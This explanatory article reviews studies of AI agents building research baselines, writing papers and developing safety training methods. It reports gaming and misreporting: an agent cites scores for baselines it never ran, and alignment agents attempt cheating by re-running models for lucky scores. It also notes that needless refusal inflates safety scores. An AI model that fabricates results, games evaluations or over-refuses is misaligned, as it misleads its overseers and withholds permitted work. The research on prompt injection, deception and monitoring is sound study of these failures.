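In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues tested how well a language model could build baselines for published research. They took 36 prediction tasks, such as predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein, from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. The papers had all used deep learning. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received a description and the training data and wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four processor cores, without internet access, a graphics card or pretrained weights. The test answers stayed outside the agent's environment. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median score.

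On a scale where the trivial predictor scores 0% and the published method 100%, the automatic baselines scored 95.5% on the median task and 85.7% on average. They equalled or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks. Of the 180 attempts, 23 crashed before making predictions. Counting those as 0% lowers the average to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

A baseline can score close to 100% and still make much larger errors than the published method. In one task, predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error is 11.2 and the published model's is 0.25. A baseline that closed 95% of the gap between them would have an error of 0.80, about three times the published model's.

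"Simple" also describes these baselines only loosely. The prompt asked for a reasonable model, and the researchers relied on the time limit and the lack of pretrained weights to keep it simple. Of the 157 scripts that worked, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a neural network library. Where a small neural network matched the published one, the paper's particular design may have been unnecessary, but deep learning may still have helped.

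Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with published scores and did not re-run the deep-learning methods with the same budget. For at least 23 tasks, the description given to the agent included the paper's reported score, though this did not reveal any answers. On nine other tasks, letting the agent revise its script for five hours raised the average from 88% to 96%, but nine tasks are too few to rule out chance.

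Information about the set-up made a large difference on one task, predicting finger forces from neural recordings. The agent's baseline matched the published method when the description specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement, but recovered only 15% of the gain when the agent had the full paper without that description. The procedure should also work for safety detectors, which are classifiers too, but a developer would have to check that the agent has the information the new method's designers had.

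### Elaborate search compared with repeated sampling

In code evolution, a language model rewrites programs over many generations, usually starting from earlier programs that score well or differ from the rest. AlphaEvolve, the best-known system, has improved several mathematical bounds. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares similar systems with two much simpler methods. In independent sampling, the model generates many programs and only the best is kept. In batch sampling, the model generates a batch of programs, then sees a random selection of those that ran without errors and generates another batch.

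They gave the simple methods and the elaborate system equal amounts of whichever resource was scarcest in each kind of task. The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat the elaborate system.

| Task | Limit | Elaborate system | Independent sampling | Batch sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 of model use per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Data-science competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
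| Optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Gideoni and colleagues also searched for scaffolds, which are programs that organise a series of calls to a language model. They limited each search by the number of scaffolds tested. Independent sampling tested 50, ShinkaEvolve tested about 60, and a system called ADAS made up to 90 evaluations. Sampling and ShinkaEvolve did about equally well. Gideoni and colleagues originally reported three domains and added the optimisation problems later.

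Most of these results are better described as matches than as wins. On the mathematical bounds, batch sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve on four problems, equally well on two and worse on three, and the researchers' budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Even so, ShinkaEvolve should have won more often if its extra complexity helped much.

For the mathematical bounds, Gideoni and colleagues used the same family of models for all methods. They also gave every method the same short prompt, because ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt contains expert hints. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles in a square in three out of three runs with the hints, and in one out of three without them. This is weak evidence that the hints help, since chance alone would produce a split this favourable to them about one time in five.

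The evidence that results depend on how people formulate the problem is stronger. On one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and every method in the study improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method they tested reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the search had. A team that gave only its own system the better formulation could easily credit the search with that gain.

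In the scaffold experiment, the systems searched for scaffolds on questions from a 2024 mathematics competition and then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 points, compared with about 5 for a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the winners also scored lower when the researchers re-tested them on the 2024 questions, so much of their additional fall came from selecting scaffolds that had scored well by luck on a noisy test. Re-testing the most promising scaffolds before choosing one let independent sampling find a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

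### Papers written by agents

An agent that can build a good baseline when asked may not do so when its task is to write a paper. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They told the agents to include at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, with the same compute and tuning as the new method.

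All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their related-work sections mentioned newer ones. One paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing method called ShapleyPipe but didn't cite it or compare against it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many papers had this problem, but they report that in 24% of the papers, the experiments departed from the plan or the manuscript, for example because a planned baseline or ablation was missing from the code. About half the papers had too little evidence, for example because they used only a single small dataset.

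The Kimi agent sometimes reported scores for baselines it had never run, and 77% of its papers contained results or settings that did not match its files, compared with 31% of Claude's and 5% of GPT-5.4's. An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference, but the researchers judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Reviewers therefore need the code and logs to check that a baseline was run.

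Ellington and colleagues used a newer model and gave it only the baseline to build, so the two studies don't show whether the newer model or the narrower task explains the better baselines. In either case, the remedy is to have a separate agent build the baseline and score it on the test set.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used AI agents to develop safety training methods. The work, from Anthropic's fellows programme, covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

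For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method could train a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The rules banned benchmark data and answers written by a stronger model.

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks per failure. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark and the trained one scores $s$, where 1 is perfect, the share of safety headroom closed is

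$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes 25% of the headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark at or below its starting level. Shares of 40%, 40% and 2.5%, for example, have an ordinary average of 27.5% but a geometric mean of 16%.

### What the held-out tests rule out

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one, so it is unlikely that the agents had only exploited quirks of the visible benchmarks. The test was weaker for power seeking and privacy, because the hidden benchmark was a different part of a benchmark that the agents could optimise.

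One experiment shows why such tests are needed. A team of agents that could see and optimise only one prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the headroom on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the winning method closed 2% of the headroom on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (−12% of the headroom).

For the remaining tests, the researchers picked the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained. This test reused the hidden benchmark, so it shows that the method works on another model but is a less independent test of new situations. Petri is a better test of new situations. It is an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst response from 1 to 10. Nobody had used Petri to choose the methods in these runs, and the methods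 reduced bad behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

The audits also suggest that the last part of the search brought little improvement. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods at different ranks, where lower scores are safer.

| Failure | Untrained model | Near the bottom | Around the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
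| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winning method did no better than a middling one. We would expect this if luck decided much of the order among the better methods, but four methods per failure are too few to tell. A monitor caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them agents deliberately relied on luck by re-running the same model in the hope of a higher score.

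All of these tests compare against the untrained model, so none shows that the agents' methods are better than simpler ones. The comparisons with human ideas and with ordinary fine-tuning are the relevant evidence on that question.

### Did the human ideas get an equal chance?

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas covering seven failures. The ideas came from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and described each method in writing. The team then implemented each method and trained the model with three random seeds.

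The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores, and their final result is the best of roughly 150 methods per failure, while the human researchers never saw a score. The best human idea on deception listed its learning rate and other settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them. The geometric mean adds to this disadvantage, because an untuned method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the humans couldn't iterate and that taking the best of so many scores biases the agents' result upward, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

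However, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, while five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130 in model use, excluding GPUs. The result therefore supports the claim that agents can find useful methods cheaply, but it doesn't show that they have better ideas than researchers. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

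Another experiment came closer to a matched comparison. The team started 30 new searches from the human ideas and 30 from directions the agents chose, with the same failures, models and rules. The two groups reached similar scores, so the gap disappeared once agents also tuned the human ideas. This suggests that most of the gap came from the search. However, the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try. In a related test on jailbreaks, teams that began with five different human ideas had lost their extra variety after about 20 methods.

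### Did ordinary fine-tuning get an equal chance?

The main experiments had no separate fine-tuning baseline, but Chen and colleagues ran something close to one for sycophancy. They repeated the search with agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Another run also allowed self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself. In every run, the agents proposed at least 150 methods, with the same training budget for each. The table shows the percentage of headroom that each run's best method closed, overall and on two of the three benchmarks.

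| Allowed methods | Overall | Feedback | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, public data | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuning with self-distillation | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| No restriction | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

This is a strong baseline because the search over fine-tuning methods was as thorough as the search over unrestricted ones. Its overall score is low partly because that score is a geometric mean, which a near-zero result on one test pulls down. The baseline closed about 40% of the headroom on the test of biased feedback but almost none on ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy. Adding self-distillation accounts for 65% of the difference between 4.5% and 26.4%. Most of the rest probably comes from activation steering, which the winning method used to make the copy less sycophantic before the model learned from it.

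The evidence covers only one failure, with one run per row. In another experiment on the same failure, Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs differed by more than the gaps between conditions, which reached 12 points. The difference between 18.7% and 26.4% could therefore be noise, but the difference between 4.5% and 26.4% is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues did not test the restricted runs' winners on the hidden benchmark or with Petri, so how much of the lead would remain in those tests is unknown.

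A system prompt is another missing baseline, as with ThinkSafe. The human proposal on deception cites an experiment in which a short instruction to be honest improved honesty under pressure by 9 to 12 points.

### Side effects and a production model

The agents' methods also probably made models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but a fall in all ten is unlikely to be a coincidence. The study rejected a method only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass.

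Refusing more requests is an even easier way to make a model look safe. In a week-long search for methods to fix ten failures together in a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed a check for needless refusals. The best method that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, the apparent gain would have more than doubled.

Finally, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The released model is a strong baseline, but the agent had used this audit to choose its data, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The winning data contained only about 2,400 examples, far fewer than published training pipelines use, but this comparison isn't matched either because the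 early version had already had some alignment training.
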